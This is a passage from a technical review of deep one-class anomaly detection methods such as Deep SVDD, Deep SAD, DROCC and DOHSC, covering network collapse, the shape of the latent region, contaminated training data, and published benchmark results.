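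Random labels helped a little in most tests and a lot in three of the stroke tests. The variance penalty did best on VOC2012 strokes but lost 5.5 to 6.1 points on WikiArt strokes. The adaptive weight caused part of this loss. With a fixed weight of 1, the variance penalty scored 78.1% and 84.6% on the two WikiArt tests. Neither remedy scored close to the transformation method on shuffled blocks or on one-against-nine CIFAR-10.

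### Do the design rules prevent collapse?

Breaking the no-bias rule did little harm under the training conditions tested. In the table, restoring the biases without either remedy changed the AUC by at most 1.6 points in nine of the ten tests and raised it by 6.3 points in the other. Reiss and colleagues also restored the biases in the small network from the 2018 experiments and found no loss of accuracy.

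Removing the biases did not always prevent collapse either. When Chong and colleagues raised the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100, the standard network and both regularised versions collapsed. A standard ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation with trainable shifts, so if these remained, the "bias-free" network still had biases. Random labels reduced the damage. On VOC2012 with 8 × 8 blocks and the soft-boundary objective, the highest learning rate lowered the AUC from 76.1% to 58.0% for the standard network and from 78.4% to 65.4% for the version with random labels.

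These figures come from the best epoch before collapse, which Chong and colleagues chose using validation data that contained anomalies. A user without known anomalies could not choose the epoch this way and might keep a collapsed network. In preliminary experiments, a small fixed variance threshold prevented collapse at high learning rates, but it could make it much harder for the network to learn useful features.

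It is unclear how often collapse occurs at ordinary learning rates. Recent papers still treat it as a serious weakness. Yang and colleagues list it first among the deficiencies of Deep SVDD. *MADCluster* (2025) warns that a fixed centre and zero biases can limit performance, and Abu Zaid and colleagues, whose invertible networks cannot collapse, make a similar point. But these papers argue from what the loss and the rules permit and do not count failed training runs. Counting them would require tracking the variance of the outputs throughout training, because the AUC from the best epoch can miss a later collapse.

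### Do software libraries keep the safeguards?

Bodziony's version in PyOD leaves out biases and batch normalisation and uses ReLU by default. It also standardises inputs by default, which turns a constant feature into zeros and stops it from acting as a bias.

However, users can switch off some of these protections. If they choose the sigmoid activation, a first layer with zero weights outputs 0.5 everywhere, and the later layers can use this constant to map every input to c. Users can also set c themselves, and c = 0 makes the all-zero network optimal. When the program computes c, it moves coordinates within 0.1 of zero to ±0.1 but leaves exact zeros unchanged. Exact zeros can occur because the output layer ends in a ReLU, which can output zero for every training input and so give a mean of exactly zero. The network can then match that coordinate of c by keeping the output at zero.

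The example in PyTorch-OOD's *Deep One-Class Learning* also leaves out every bias and explains why. The library's loss function can't enforce this safeguard because it receives only the network's outputs and the centre, so a user who combines it with an ordinary network that has biases loses the protection. The example also uses the mean output as the centre without moving small coordinates away from zero.

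### Training against artificial anomalies

Another way to prevent collapse is to train the network to separate the normal data from other data. The review by Ruff and colleagues lists artificial anomalies as one possible solution, along with reconstruction losses and frozen networks. *DROCC* (Goyal, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) generates such anomalies close to the normal data.

DROCC (Deep Robust One-Class Classification) assumes that normal data lie on a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, that is nearly flat over short distances. It also assumes that the training data cover this surface well, so most points more than a small distance r from the training data are anomalous. The method trains a classifier f to minimise

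λ‖θ‖² + Σᵢ [ℓ(f(xᵢ), 1) + μ max ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), −1)],

where θ contains the weights, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and the labels 1 and −1 mean normal and anomalous. The maximum is over artificial points x̃ᵢ whose distance from xᵢ is between r and γr, where γ is usually 2, or 1 for images.

To find x̃ᵢ, DROCC adds random noise to xᵢ and then takes several steps in the direction that raises the network's score for the normal class. After each step, it moves the point back into the allowed range of distances from xᵢ. The network then learns to classify the result as anomalous. With μ = 1, a constant classifier has an average loss of at least 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 per training input, while the loss of a classifier that separates the two groups can approach zero.

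In principle, every artificial point should be at least r from all the training data. Checking this takes a lot of computation, so DROCC checks only the distance from xᵢ, and some of the points it treats as anomalies could be normal. Goyal and colleagues report that the search did not produce normal points in practice.

On one-against-nine CIFAR-10, DROCC averaged 74.2% and Deep SVDD 64.8%. Replacing the adversarial search with random points at the same distances lowered DROCC's average to 69.3%, so the search accounts for about half of the gain. On ten ImageNet classes, DROCC averaged 72.8% and Deep SVDD 63.3%. The gains were smaller on two time-series datasets, with 98.2% against 94.8% for epileptic seizures and 70.2% against 68.4% for a spoken keyword.

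Goyal and colleagues cite Deep SVDD's low accuracy as evidence that its safeguards are often insufficient. They do not show that those Deep SVDD networks had collapsed, and poor features can also cause low accuracy. The comparison also favours DROCC, because they chose its radius separately for each CIFAR-10 class, with values from 8 to 40, but took the Deep SVDD figures from the 2018 experiments. They describe the choice of radius as critical. *Universal Anomaly Detection at the LHC* (2024), which applied DROCC to particle collisions, used known signals during validation to stabilise it and choose its settings, something a user with only normal data cannot do.

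The manifold assumption can also fail. DROCC learned an accurate boundary for points along a two-dimensional sine wave. After Goyal and colleagues added eight dimensions of random noise, DROCC needed a much larger radius, and its boundary became as inaccurate as Deep SVDD's.

### Do labelled anomalies prevent collapse?

Deep SAD's inverse loss becomes very large when the network maps a known anomaly to c. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* therefore states that collapse is not a problem with "sufficiently many" labelled anomalies, but gives no number. Its experiments still used networks without biases.

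Labels rule out a constant map to c, but a network with biases can still map everything to another point. Let p be the share of labelled anomalies in the training data and d the squared distance of the common output from c. At η = 1 and without weight decay, the loss is

(1 − p)d + p/d,

and its smallest value is 2√(p(1 − p)). For p = 1%, this is about 0.20. For one labelled anomaly in 5,000 training inputs, it is only about 0.03. A network that separates the labelled anomalies from the rest can approach zero loss, so the constant map is not optimal, but with few labels there is little to gain from leaving it. Most training steps would also ignore the label: with one anomaly in 5,000 inputs, 96% of batches of 200 contain none, and those batches simply pull everything towards c.

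With more labels, biases seem to matter little. When labelled anomalies made up about a tenth of the training images in the one-against-nine CIFAR-10 test, Chong and colleagues found an AUC of 80.9% for standard Deep SAD and 80.8% with biases. The AUC was 81.2% with random labels and 80.0% with the variance penalty.

When there are very few labels, the network can also memorise the known anomalies, mapping them far from c and everything else almost exactly to c. The loss is then close to zero and the network is no longer constant, but any anomaly that does not resemble the known ones still gets a score near zero.

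## Is the region that normal data occupy really a ball?

Deep SVDD and Deep SAD accept an input if its output vector lies close enough to the centre c, so the region they accept in latent space is a ball. Training pulls the outputs for normal data towards c but does not ensure that they fill a ball around it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Compression for Anomaly Detection*, raise three objections to using a ball. The outputs may form an ellipsoid, they leave the middle of the ball empty in high dimensions, and a limited number of training points is very sparse in a high-dimensional ball.

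### A low loss does not make the data round

When c is the mean of the outputs, the one-class loss is the sum of their variances in each dimension. Two-dimensional outputs with variance 1 in each dimension therefore have the same loss as outputs with variances 1.96 and 0.04. The first set forms a round cloud, and the second forms an ellipse seven times as long as it is wide.

Suppose the outputs in the elongated case are Gaussian. A circle that holds 95% of them has a radius of about 2.75. A normal input two standard deviations out along the wide direction is 2.8 from the center, so the detector flags it. An anomaly ten standard deviations out along the narrow direction is only 2 from the center, so the detector misses it. An ellipse holding the same 95% would have less than a quarter of the circle's area.

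Zhang and colleagues plotted three-dimensional outputs for two collections of molecules. The outputs were visibly elongated when nothing in the network equalised their spread. The plots show that the problem can occur but not how much it reduces accuracy. In Rippel and colleagues' comparison, the Mahalanobis distance beat the plain distance by almost 14 points, which suggests that the loss can be large, though their features came from a pretrained network and not from Deep SVDD.

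### The empty centre

The 2018 network for CIFAR-10 has 128 outputs. If these followed a standard Gaussian centred on c, the squared distance from c would be a sum of 128 squared coordinates, with mean 128 and standard deviation 16. The distance would typically be about 11.3, with a standard deviation of 0.7, so about 95% of normal inputs would lie between 9.9 and 12.7 from c. Fewer than one in 100,000 would lie within 8.

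This happens even though the density is highest at the centre. The volume of a thin shell of radius r grows as r¹²⁷, and over most of the range this growth outweighs the falling density, so almost all the data lie in a shell away from the centre.

Deep SVDD gives an input at the centre c the lowest possible score, even though no normal input lies near c. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an input should count as anomalous. They simulated 10,000 normal points from a standard Gaussian in 16 dimensions, along with three groups of anomalies. One group had a tenth of the normal variance and a mean drawn at random between 0 and 1 in each dimension. Its points typically lie about 2.6 from the centre, compared with about 3.9 for normal points, so a detector that scores points only by their distance from the centre rates these anomalies as more normal than typical normal points.

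The simulation shows that a cluster of anomalies can sit inside the shell, but not whether a single point at the centre is anomalous. Judged by density, the centre of a standard Gaussian is its most normal point, and the minimum-volume set is a ball that includes it. A better reason to doubt that points near the centre are normal is that nothing in the Deep SVDD loss keeps anomalies away from c. Zhang and colleagues found anomalous molecules near the centre in the real dataset COX2. But their network had only four outputs, and the distance of points from the centre of a four-dimensional standard Gaussian is typically 1.9 with a spread of 0.7, so the points do not form a thin shell. High dimension is therefore not needed to explain their result.

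### Do real outputs form a shell?

Trained outputs need not be Gaussian, so Zhang and colleagues proved a more general bound. Let f be a function that turns the k-dimensional outputs into a standard Gaussian and never stretches a distance by more than a factor η, its Lipschitz constant. Let ε be a limit on how far f(c) can lie from the centre of that Gaussian. Then, for any t ≥ 0, a normal input's distance from c is at least

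(√(k − 2√(kt)) − ε)/η

with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ. For k = 128, t = 3 and ε = 0, at least 95% of normal inputs lie farther than 9.4/η from c.

The bound is useful only if η is small. Suppose 127 outputs have standard deviation 1 and the last has standard deviation 0.01. The obvious choice of f multiplies the last output by 100, so η = 100 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.09, while the typical distance is still 11.3. The data still form a shell, but the bound is far too weak to show it.

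If instead one output has standard deviation 1 and the other 127 have 0.01, there is no shell. Nearly all the variation is along one line, and about 13% of normal inputs lie within a tenth of the 95% radius (the distance from the center that contains 95% of them). A shell requires similar spread in many directions, while an ellipsoid has unequal spread, so the more strongly one objection applies to a network, the less the other usually does.

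### How thinly do the data fill the ball?

For n training points in a k-dimensional ball of radius r, the average number of points per unit of volume is

nΓ(k/2 + 1)/(π^(k/2) rᵏ),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With 1,000 points and a radius of 5, Zhang and colleagues calculate about 12.7 points per unit in two dimensions, 0.06 in five and less than 0.0001 in ten. They conclude that a high-dimensional ball contains large holes in which no training data support calling an input normal.

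The holes are real, but these figures measure them poorly, because a unit of area and a unit of ten-dimensional volume are not comparable. Changing only the unit of length, so that the radius becomes 0.5, reverses the order. The density is then about 1,300 in two dimensions and 400,000 in ten.

Comparing distances avoids this problem. Two random points from the 128-dimensional Gaussian are about 16 apart, but each is only about 11.3 from the centre. Even normal inputs therefore have no close neighbours in the training data. This leaves plenty of room for anomalies inside the ball, though whether any land there depends on the network.

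### Equalising the spread

For the ellipsoid problem, Zhang and colleagues add a projection layer after the encoder and call the method Deep Orthogonal Hypersphere Contraction, or DOHSC. The encoder's outputs for a batch of b inputs form a matrix Z with one row per input. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as Z = UΛVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in latent space, and the numbers on the diagonal of Λ measure how far the batch extends along each. The layer keeps the first k′ directions and divides by these extents:

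Z̃ = Z V_k′ Λ_k′⁻¹, which gives Z̃ᵀZ̃ = I.

Every projected coordinate then has the same sum of squares over the batch, and the coordinates are orthogonal to each other. In the two-output example, the ellipse becomes a circle. The remaining steps follow Deep SVDD, with the mean projected output as the centre c̃ and a quantile of the training distances as the threshold.

The constraint leaves the loss with little to minimise, however. It fixes the total squared length of the batch at k′, so the mean squared distance is

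k′/b − 2⟨c̃, m⟩ + ‖c̃‖²,

where m is the mean of the projected batch. The first and last terms are constants, so apart from weight decay, training can lower the loss only by moving m. This rules out a constant output whenever k′ is above 1. It also means that DOHSC cannot owe its accuracy to squeezing normal data into an ever smaller ball. The rescaling itself is a likelier source. It is close to whitening, which Reiss and colleagues found to improve pretrained features as much as Deep SVDD's training did.

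Data can also be spread equally in every direction without filling a ball. Four clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in every direction, but the circle around them is mostly empty.

The best evidence for equalising the spread comes from graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links. Zhang and colleagues used six collections of molecules, proteins and social networks, and treated each class in turn as normal, which gave 13 tasks. They compared DOHSC with a version that projects onto the same kind of directions but does not rescale them. The average AUC was about 61% without rescaling and 76% with it. On one class of COLLAB, a collection of scientific collaboration networks, rescaling raised the AUC from 60.7% to 91.9%.

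### Cutting out the core

The second method, Deep Orthogonal Bi-Hypersphere Compression (DO2HSC), accepts only inputs that lie between two concentric spheres. It trains DOHSC for a while, sets the outer radius r_max to the (1 − ν) quantile of the training distances and the inner radius r_min to the ν quantile, and then fixes both. With dᵢ now standing for the distance itself and not its square, further training minimises the average of

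max{dᵢ, r_max} − min{dᵢ, r_min}

plus weight decay. An input between the spheres contributes the constant r_max − r_min and has no effect on the weights. An input beyond the outer sphere is pulled inwards, and an input within the inner sphere is pushed outwards.

The anomaly score is (d − r_max)(d − r_min), which is negative between the spheres and positive elsewhere. For the 128-dimensional Gaussian, the 1% and 99% quantiles of d are about 9.7 and 13.0. With these as r_min and r_max, an input at the typical distance of 11.3 scores about −2.7, one at distance 14 scores 4.3, and one at the centre scores 126.

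Completing the square gives

(d − r_max)(d − r_min) = (d − M)² − h²,

where M is the midpoint of the two radii and h is half the gap between them. The score therefore ranks inputs only by how far their distance is from M. The width of the shell affects where the detector raises an alarm, but once the network is trained, it does not affect the AUC.

### How much volume does the core contain?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the shell is a more compact region than the ball. If both contain all the training data and have the same outer radius, the shell has more data per unit of volume by a factor of

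1/(1 − (r_min/r_max)ᵏ).

They give examples in which this factor is large. In ten dimensions, an inner radius that is 99% of the outer one makes the region about 10.5 times as dense. When the inner radius is 90% of the outer one, the factor is about 1.5 in ten dimensions and barely above 1 in 50.

The factor tends to 1 as k grows with the ratio of the radii fixed, because the core of a high-dimensional ball contains almost none of its volume. In the 128-dimensional example, (9.7/13.0)¹²⁸ is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so removing the core barely changes the density. The gain in density is also small for Gaussian data in low dimensions. With the 1% and 99% quantiles again as radii, the distances that Zhang and colleagues tabulate for Gaussians in 1 to 500 dimensions never give a gain above 0.5%. A substantial gain needs a much thinner shell than a Gaussian produces.

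The shell takes up more volume than a ball that holds the same share of normal data. For the 128-dimensional Gaussian, the shell between the 1% and 99% quantiles of distance from the center holds 98% of the data. A ball can hold 98% with a radius of about 12.8, because it does not have to leave out the innermost 1%, and its volume is only about a seventh of the shell's. The case for removing the core therefore depends on whether the network maps anomalies there, not on volume.

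### What the experiments show

The table shows average AUC for the image and graph tests, and the F1 score for Thyroid and Arrhythmia, two medical datasets. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Test | Deep SVDD | DOHSC | DO2HSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AUC) | 64.8% | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (AUC) | 87.4% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Six graph collections (AUC) | 58.1% | 76.2% | 79.3% |
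| Thyroid (F1) | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Arrhythmia (F1) | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for Deep SVDD come from the 2018 paper. Zhang and colleagues used the same type of network, but they prepared the data as in the DROCC experiments and trained on a different schedule. These changes may account for some of DOHSC's 11.8-point gain. On Fashion-MNIST, they gave Deep SVDD the same architecture as their own methods, and DOHSC's gain was 3.2 points. Results for a single method can also vary between papers. Goyal and colleagues reported an average of 74.2% for DROCC on CIFAR-10, but Zhang and colleagues got 69.6% when they ran its code.

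On Thyroid, the paper reports the F1 score of DO2HSC as 0.98 ± 0.59. The 0.59 can't be a standard deviation on the same scale, because F1 scores lie between 0 and 1, and ten runs that average 0.98 can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.06. The 0.59 is most likely in percentage points, which would make it 0.0059.

Removing the core added 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on Fashion-MNIST. It also raised the average on all 13 graph tasks, but the median gain was only 1.4 points, and the standard deviations were often between 2 and 6. The gain was much larger on one class of ER_MD, a collection of molecules, where the AUC rose from 51.8% to 73.5%. On that class, many anomalies probably did lie close to the centre.

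Another experiment suggests how noisy the graph results are. When Zhang and colleagues varied ν in DOHSC, the AUC on the other ER_MD class ranged from 51.4% to 75.0%. But in DOHSC, ν only sets the threshold, and the score is d² minus the squared threshold, so changing ν shifts every score by the same amount and cannot change the AUC. Unless ν also affected training in some way the formulas leave out, the differences must come from variation between runs. Gains of one or two points on such data are therefore weak evidence.

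### Filling the ball on purpose

Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, also object to the empty space. They trained Deep SVDD with two outputs on the Thyroid dataset and plotted the results. A large part of the circle contained no normal data, yet a smaller circle around the same centre would have excluded many normal points. The output space had only two dimensions, so high dimensionality can't be the cause of the empty space. The loss limits the average distance of normal data from c, and any arrangement with the same average distance does equally well.

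Their method chooses a shape in advance and trains the network to fill it. An encoder f maps the normal data to latent space and a decoder g reconstructs them. With n training inputs, the objective is

minimise MMD²(encoded data, target samples) + (λ/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖².

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two samples are. It uses a kernel to compare the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between them. The second term keeps enough information in the encoding to reconstruct each input.

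Xiao and colleagues tried four targets: a Gaussian cut off at a fixed radius, a uniform distribution in a ball, one between two concentric spheres, and one on the surface of a sphere. They report these average AUCs:

| Target | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated Gaussian | 93.8% | 71.3% |
| Uniform in a ball | 93.1% | 72.2% |
| Uniform between spheres | 93.5% | 72.0% |
| Uniform on a sphere | 94.7% | 72.0% |

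By the points-per-volume measure, the surface of a sphere is infinitely denser than a ball, since it has no volume. But on CIFAR-10, the results for all four targets are within one point of each other. The three uniform targets are almost the same distribution, because the network had 128 outputs, and in a uniformly filled ball of that dimension, half the points lie within 0.6% of the radius from the surface.

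Keeping information about each input mattered much more than the target's shape. In one variant, the decoder no longer had to reconstruct each image, only to produce outputs that resembled the training data as a group. With the same sphere target, the AUC fell from 94.7% to at most 80.3% on Fashion-MNIST and from 72.0% to at most 69.1% on CIFAR-10. A network can fill the required shape perfectly and still discard the information that distinguishes normal inputs from anomalies.

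For the figures in the table, Xiao and colleagues scored each input by its average distance to the nearest encoded training points, because this usually worked better than a score based on the radius. Such a score can detect holes in a low-dimensional latent space, but it doesn't solve the problem of the empty centre in high dimensions. With 5,000 training points from the 128-dimensional Gaussian, the centre would still look more normal than a typical normal input, because its nearest training point is about 9 away and the input's is about 13 away.

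On Thyroid, the method reached an F1 score of about 0.97 with every target, compared with 0.73 for Deep SVDD. The image results should be read with more caution, because Xiao and colleagues chose λ and the number of neighbours separately for each class. A user without known anomalies would have little basis for choosing these values.

Later methods use other shapes. *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates* (2026) gathers normal data into a dense region around one direction on a sphere, because data spread over the entire surface are too sparse. *A Unified Anomaly Synthesis Strategy with Gradient Ascent for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) uses either a ball or a curved surface for each product category. To choose, it averages the category's training images and measures how compact the average image's frequency spectrum is.

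### Learning the centre and radius

Yang and colleagues keep the ball but let training decide where it lies and how large it is. Their method, IMD-AD (Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection), places two spheres around c. Normal data should lie within radius R, and known anomalies outside radius √(R² + ρ²), where ρ controls the margin. For m normal and q anomalous training examples, with sᵢ for the squared distance from c, the objective is

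minimise R² − νρ² + (1/ν₁m) Σ_normal max{0, sᵢ − R²} + (1/ν₂q) Σ_anomalous max{0, R² + ρ² − sⱼ}

plus weight decay. By the same kind of argument as for soft-boundary Deep SVDD, at the optimum at most a share (1 + ν)ν₁ of the normal training data lies outside the inner sphere, and at most a share νν₂ of the anomalies lies inside the outer one.

To learn c and R along with the other weights, Yang and colleagues expand the square:

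‖φ(x) − c‖² − R² = ‖φ(x)‖² + ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ + b,

where w = −2c and b = ‖c‖² − R². The last two terms are what an ordinary final layer computes, so its weights can represent the centre and its bias the radius. The method also requires ‖c‖ = 1, which gives R² = 1 − b. This makes c and R trainable by gradient descent, but the accepted region is exactly as round as before.

Because of the term −νρ², a network that has separated the known anomalies from the normal data can keep lowering the loss by pushing the anomalies outwards and increasing ρ. Deep SAD's inverse loss avoids this problem. Weight decay slows the growth but does not bound it in a network with several layers. Yang and colleagues nonetheless report that training settled after about 40 epochs on two synthetic datasets, and their procedure stops training when the validation loss stops improving.

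The final decision boundary is meant to lie halfway between the two spheres, but the published formula sets its radius to R² plus half the gap. The first term should be R, which equals R² only when R is 0 or 1. This error affects which inputs the detector flags but not the AUC.

On CIFAR-10, IMD-AD averaged 83.4%, compared with 73.8% for DROCC and 64.8% for Deep SVDD. But IMD-AD also trained on a random tenth of the anomalous images, about 4,500 anomalies for 5,000 normal images, drawn from all nine classes that counted as anomalies in the test. Its lead over Deep SVDD is therefore weak evidence that learning c and R helps. The Deep SVDD figures are again those from 2018, and the experiments did not include Deep SAD.

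SSLM, an older kernel method that also uses a small sphere, a margin and known anomalies, is a fairer comparison. It scored 70.9% on CIFAR-10. On three tabular datasets, IMD-AD beat it by 4.8 and 3.9 points on two and lost by 2.0 on the third. Yang and colleagues also added their changes to Deep SVDD one at a time. The AUC on CIFAR-10 rose when they added the anomalies, again when they added the margin, and again when they learned c and R during training. So learning the sphere probably helps somewhat, at least when there are thousands of labelled anomalies. A follow-up, *Interpretable Multi-Hypersphere Deep Anomaly Detection for Open-set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), fits a separate sphere to each known normal class.

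### Letting the boundary bend

Kernel SVDD can fit a region that isn't round in its input space. *Deep Convolutional Large-Margin ℓp-SVDD for Visual Anomaly Detection* (Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo, 2026) applies kernel SVDD in latent space. A network turns an image into a feature vector z, and a Gaussian kernel maps z into a further space, where the method fits a sphere.

With Φ for the kernel's map, C for the centre in its space and r for the radius, the conditions are

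‖Φ(z) − C‖² ≤ r² − ρ² + ξ for normal examples,

‖Φ(z) − C‖² ≥ r² + ρ² − ξ for known anomalies.

The objective makes r² small and ρ² large, and penalises the p-th power of each slack ξ. A larger p gives more weight to one big violation relative to several small ones. Most of the experiments used p = 2.

In each training epoch, the method first fits the sphere with the network fixed. This is a convex problem, so any local optimum is also global. It then adjusts the network with the sphere fixed, so that normal images move inwards and anomalies outwards. The kernel bandwidth stays at a value computed from the initial features. When Dastmalchi Saei and Rahimzadeh Arashloo recomputed it every epoch, validation results became increasingly unstable because the features and the kernel kept adapting to each other.

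The network was a 50-layer ResNet already trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUCs with one labelled anomaly for every ten normal images. The frozen version fits the kernel boundary but doesn't adjust the network.

| Dataset | Deep SAD | Kernel boundary, frozen network | Kernel boundary, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.2% | 90.2% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 97.7% |
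| CIFAR-100 | 89.1% | 92.3% | 96.2% |

On CIFAR-10, adapting the features added 11 points, while the flexible boundary on fixed features was barely better than Deep SAD. The experiments do not include the same trained network with an ordinary sphere, so they don't isolate the flexible boundary's contribution. PANDA, which trains pretrained features towards a single fixed centre, reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without any labelled anomalies. A well-trained network may map normal data into a region round enough for a simple boundary to work.

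Adapting the network can also lower accuracy when normal examples are scarce. In a separate test on ImageNet classes of very unequal size, the frozen version averaged 78.6% balanced accuracy on the classes with the fewest training images, while the trained version averaged 72.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average share of each class that the method classified correctly.

The kernel brings back some of the computation and memory use that Deep SVDD had removed, since fitting the boundary requires comparing training points with each other. On CIFAR-10, with half as many anomalies as normal images, the exact kernel needed about 275 MB of memory and gave an AUC of 98.2%. An approximation based on 64 reference points needed 4 MB and gave 97.8%.

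## What if the training data contain anomalies or several kinds of normal?

Deep SVDD treats all its training data as normal, and Deep SAD does the same with its unlabelled data. But large datasets often contain anomalies that nobody has noticed, such as a fraud in a bank's records. This is called contamination. Even a clean dataset can mix several kinds of normal data, or include a kind so rare that the network learns little about it. Both methods pull all these points towards a single centre.

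### How hidden anomalies distort the detector

The pull on an output is proportional to its distance from c, so training pulls hardest on the points that least resemble the rest. A hidden anomaly five times as far from c as a normal input is pulled five times as hard and adds 25 times as much to the loss. If 95 normal training points lie at distance 1 and five hidden anomalies at distance 5, the anomalies account for 57% of the loss (125 of 220). The network can reduce their share by suppressing the features that distinguish them from normal inputs.

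Suppose a tenth of the training data for the motor detector with perfectly steady voltage came from motors running at the usual temperature but three times the rated voltage. With the same starting weights of (0.5, 1), the centre is now 1.2 instead of 1, and the loss is smallest at the weights (0, 0.8). A normal motor then scores (0.8 − 1.2)² = 0.16, and a motor at three times the rated voltage still scores higher, at 1.44, though this is down from 4 with clean data. But the hidden anomalies make the detector miss milder faults of the same kind. A motor at 1.5 times the rated voltage scores zero, and any motor between one and two times the rated voltage scores lower than every normal motor.

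*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* suggests computing c only from inputs known to be normal, if there are enough of them. This does not help much if the loss still includes the anomalies. In the motor example, it moves c back to 1, but the best voltage weight then falls to 2/3, so a motor at 1.5 times the rated voltage still scores zero.

### How much accuracy is lost

The same paper measured the effect by adding hidden anomalies to the one-against-nine tests. They made up between 0% and 20% of the unlabelled data and came from all nine anomalous classes. Labelled anomalies from a single class made up 5% of the training set. The table gives the average AUC over 90 runs without contamination and with 20%:

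| Method | MNIST, 0% | MNIST, 20% | Fashion-MNIST, 0% | Fashion-MNIST, 20% | CIFAR-10, 0% | CIFAR-10, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SAD | 96.7% | 86.6% | 90.5% | 74.8% | 77.9% | 68.5% |
| Deep SVDD | 92.8% | 81.5% | 89.2% | 69.3% | 60.9% | 57.0% |
| SSAD on raw pixels | 97.9% | 87.4% | 94.0% | 81.9% | 73.8% | 67.8% |
| SSAD on autoencoder features | 97.4% | 82.1% | 90.5% | 74.3% | 73.3% | 67.9% |
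| One-class SVM on raw pixels | 96.0% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 86.3% | 62.0% | 60.3% |
| Isolation forest on raw pixels | 85.4% | 78.7% | 91.6% | 88.4% | 60.0% | 57.9% |

The paper concludes that Deep SAD "proves to be most robust", especially on CIFAR-10, but "most accurate on CIFAR-10" would be a fairer description. Deep SAD had the highest AUC on that dataset at every level of contamination, but it also lost 9.4 points, more than any other method in the table, and its lead over the better version of SSAD shrank from 4.1 points to 0.6. Part of the reason is that several of the other methods started not far above chance and had less room to fall. But even as a share of its advantage over chance (an AUC of 50%), Deep SAD lost about a third, compared with about a quarter for SSAD and a fifth for the isolation forest. On Fashion-MNIST, Deep SAD fell by 15.7 points and ended 13.6 points behind the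 isolation forest.

With 6,000 normal images and 20% contamination, the training data contained 1,500 hidden anomalies. Only about one in nine belonged to the labelled class, which limited how much the labels could help. As contamination rose, Deep SAD's advantage over Deep SVDD grew from 1.3 to 5.5 points on Fashion-MNIST but shrank from 17.0 to 11.5 on CIFAR-10.

Knowing the contamination rate would not have solved the problem for Deep SVDD either. Its figures are the better of the one-class and soft-boundary results, and the values tried for ν included 0.1, which matches 10% contamination. At that level, the AUC on Fashion-MNIST was still only 76.2%. Soft-boundary training still pulls in the points outside the sphere, which are the most likely to be anomalies.

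### Why an isolation forest holds up better

Each tree in an isolation forest splits a small sample of the training data at a random value within the range of a randomly chosen feature, then splits each part again in the same way. Points in sparse regions usually need the fewest splits to isolate, so they get the highest anomaly scores.

The experiment used 100 trees, each built from a sample of 256 images. At 20% contamination, about 51 images in each sample were anomalies. These anomalies make the regions around them denser, which lowers their scores somewhat, but no step of the method moves them closer to the normal data.

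Other results from the same experiment suggest that the pull towards c causes most of the drop in performance on Fashion-MNIST. When the training data were contaminated, a one-class SVM applied to an autoencoder's outputs fell only from 91.2% to 88.1%, and an isolation forest rose from 82.5% to 86.3%. Deep SVDD, which starts from the same kind of autoencoder, lost 19.9 points. So the pre-trained features were still useful, and the later training made them worse.

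Similar evidence about isolation forests comes from industrial control. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack data to the normal training data of a water-treatment plant, in amounts of 1% to 10%. Of the 11 detectors tested, isolation forests, SVMs and two other simple methods stayed relatively stable. Methods based on distances to neighbours or on local density degraded most, and autoencoders were in between. Accuracy on clean data did not predict which detectors would remain stable. The test did not include Deep SVDD, and Ozbek and colleagues set the thresholds using clean, labelled data, which a real plant might not have.

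### Giving suspicious inputs less weight

One remedy is to train the detector, use its scores to judge which training inputs look suspicious, and train again with less weight on those. Kim, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *An Iterative Method for Unsupervised Robust Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination*, give an input with score s the weight

w = 1/(1 + exp(4(s − M)/g)),

where M is the median training score and g is the distance from the median to the lowest or highest score, whichever is closer. If the scores run from 1 to 20 with a median of 3, then g = 2. An input that scores 1 gets a weight of 0.98, one that scores 3 gets 0.5, and one that scores 5 gets 0.02.

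The formula avoids estimating the contamination rate by always giving half the training data a weight of 0.5 or less, so it discounts many normal points even when there are no anomalies.

The table gives AUCs for Deep SVDD before and after reweighting. The last column is for an ordinary normalising flow without any reweighting:

| Dataset | Contamination | Deep SVDD | Deep SVDD, reweighted | Flow |
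|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 31.6% | 68.2% | 80.7% | 72.3% |
| Arrhythmia | 14.6% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 84.4% |
| Cardio | 9.6% | 64.5% | 85.3% | 86.9% |
| Thyroid | 2.5% | 78.3% | 86.7% | 96.3% |
| Satimage-2 | 1.2% | 86.7% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20% | 68.4% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 89.4% |

Reweighting helped a lot on the tabular datasets (the first five) but hardly at all on images. Part of the difficulty is knowing when to stop reweighting. Kim and colleagues keep the round in which the fewest inputs moved between the lower and upper halves of the ranking. On Fashion-MNIST with 5% contamination, the best round reached 83.9%, but this rule picked one slightly worse than no reweighting. Across all their datasets and detectors, the rule achieved 58.7% of the possible improvement.

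The choice of detector often mattered more than reweighting. Across the three tests on MNIST and another on Fashion-MNIST, the flow without reweighting beat Deep SVDD with reweighting in ten of eleven cases.

### Using suspected anomalies as labels

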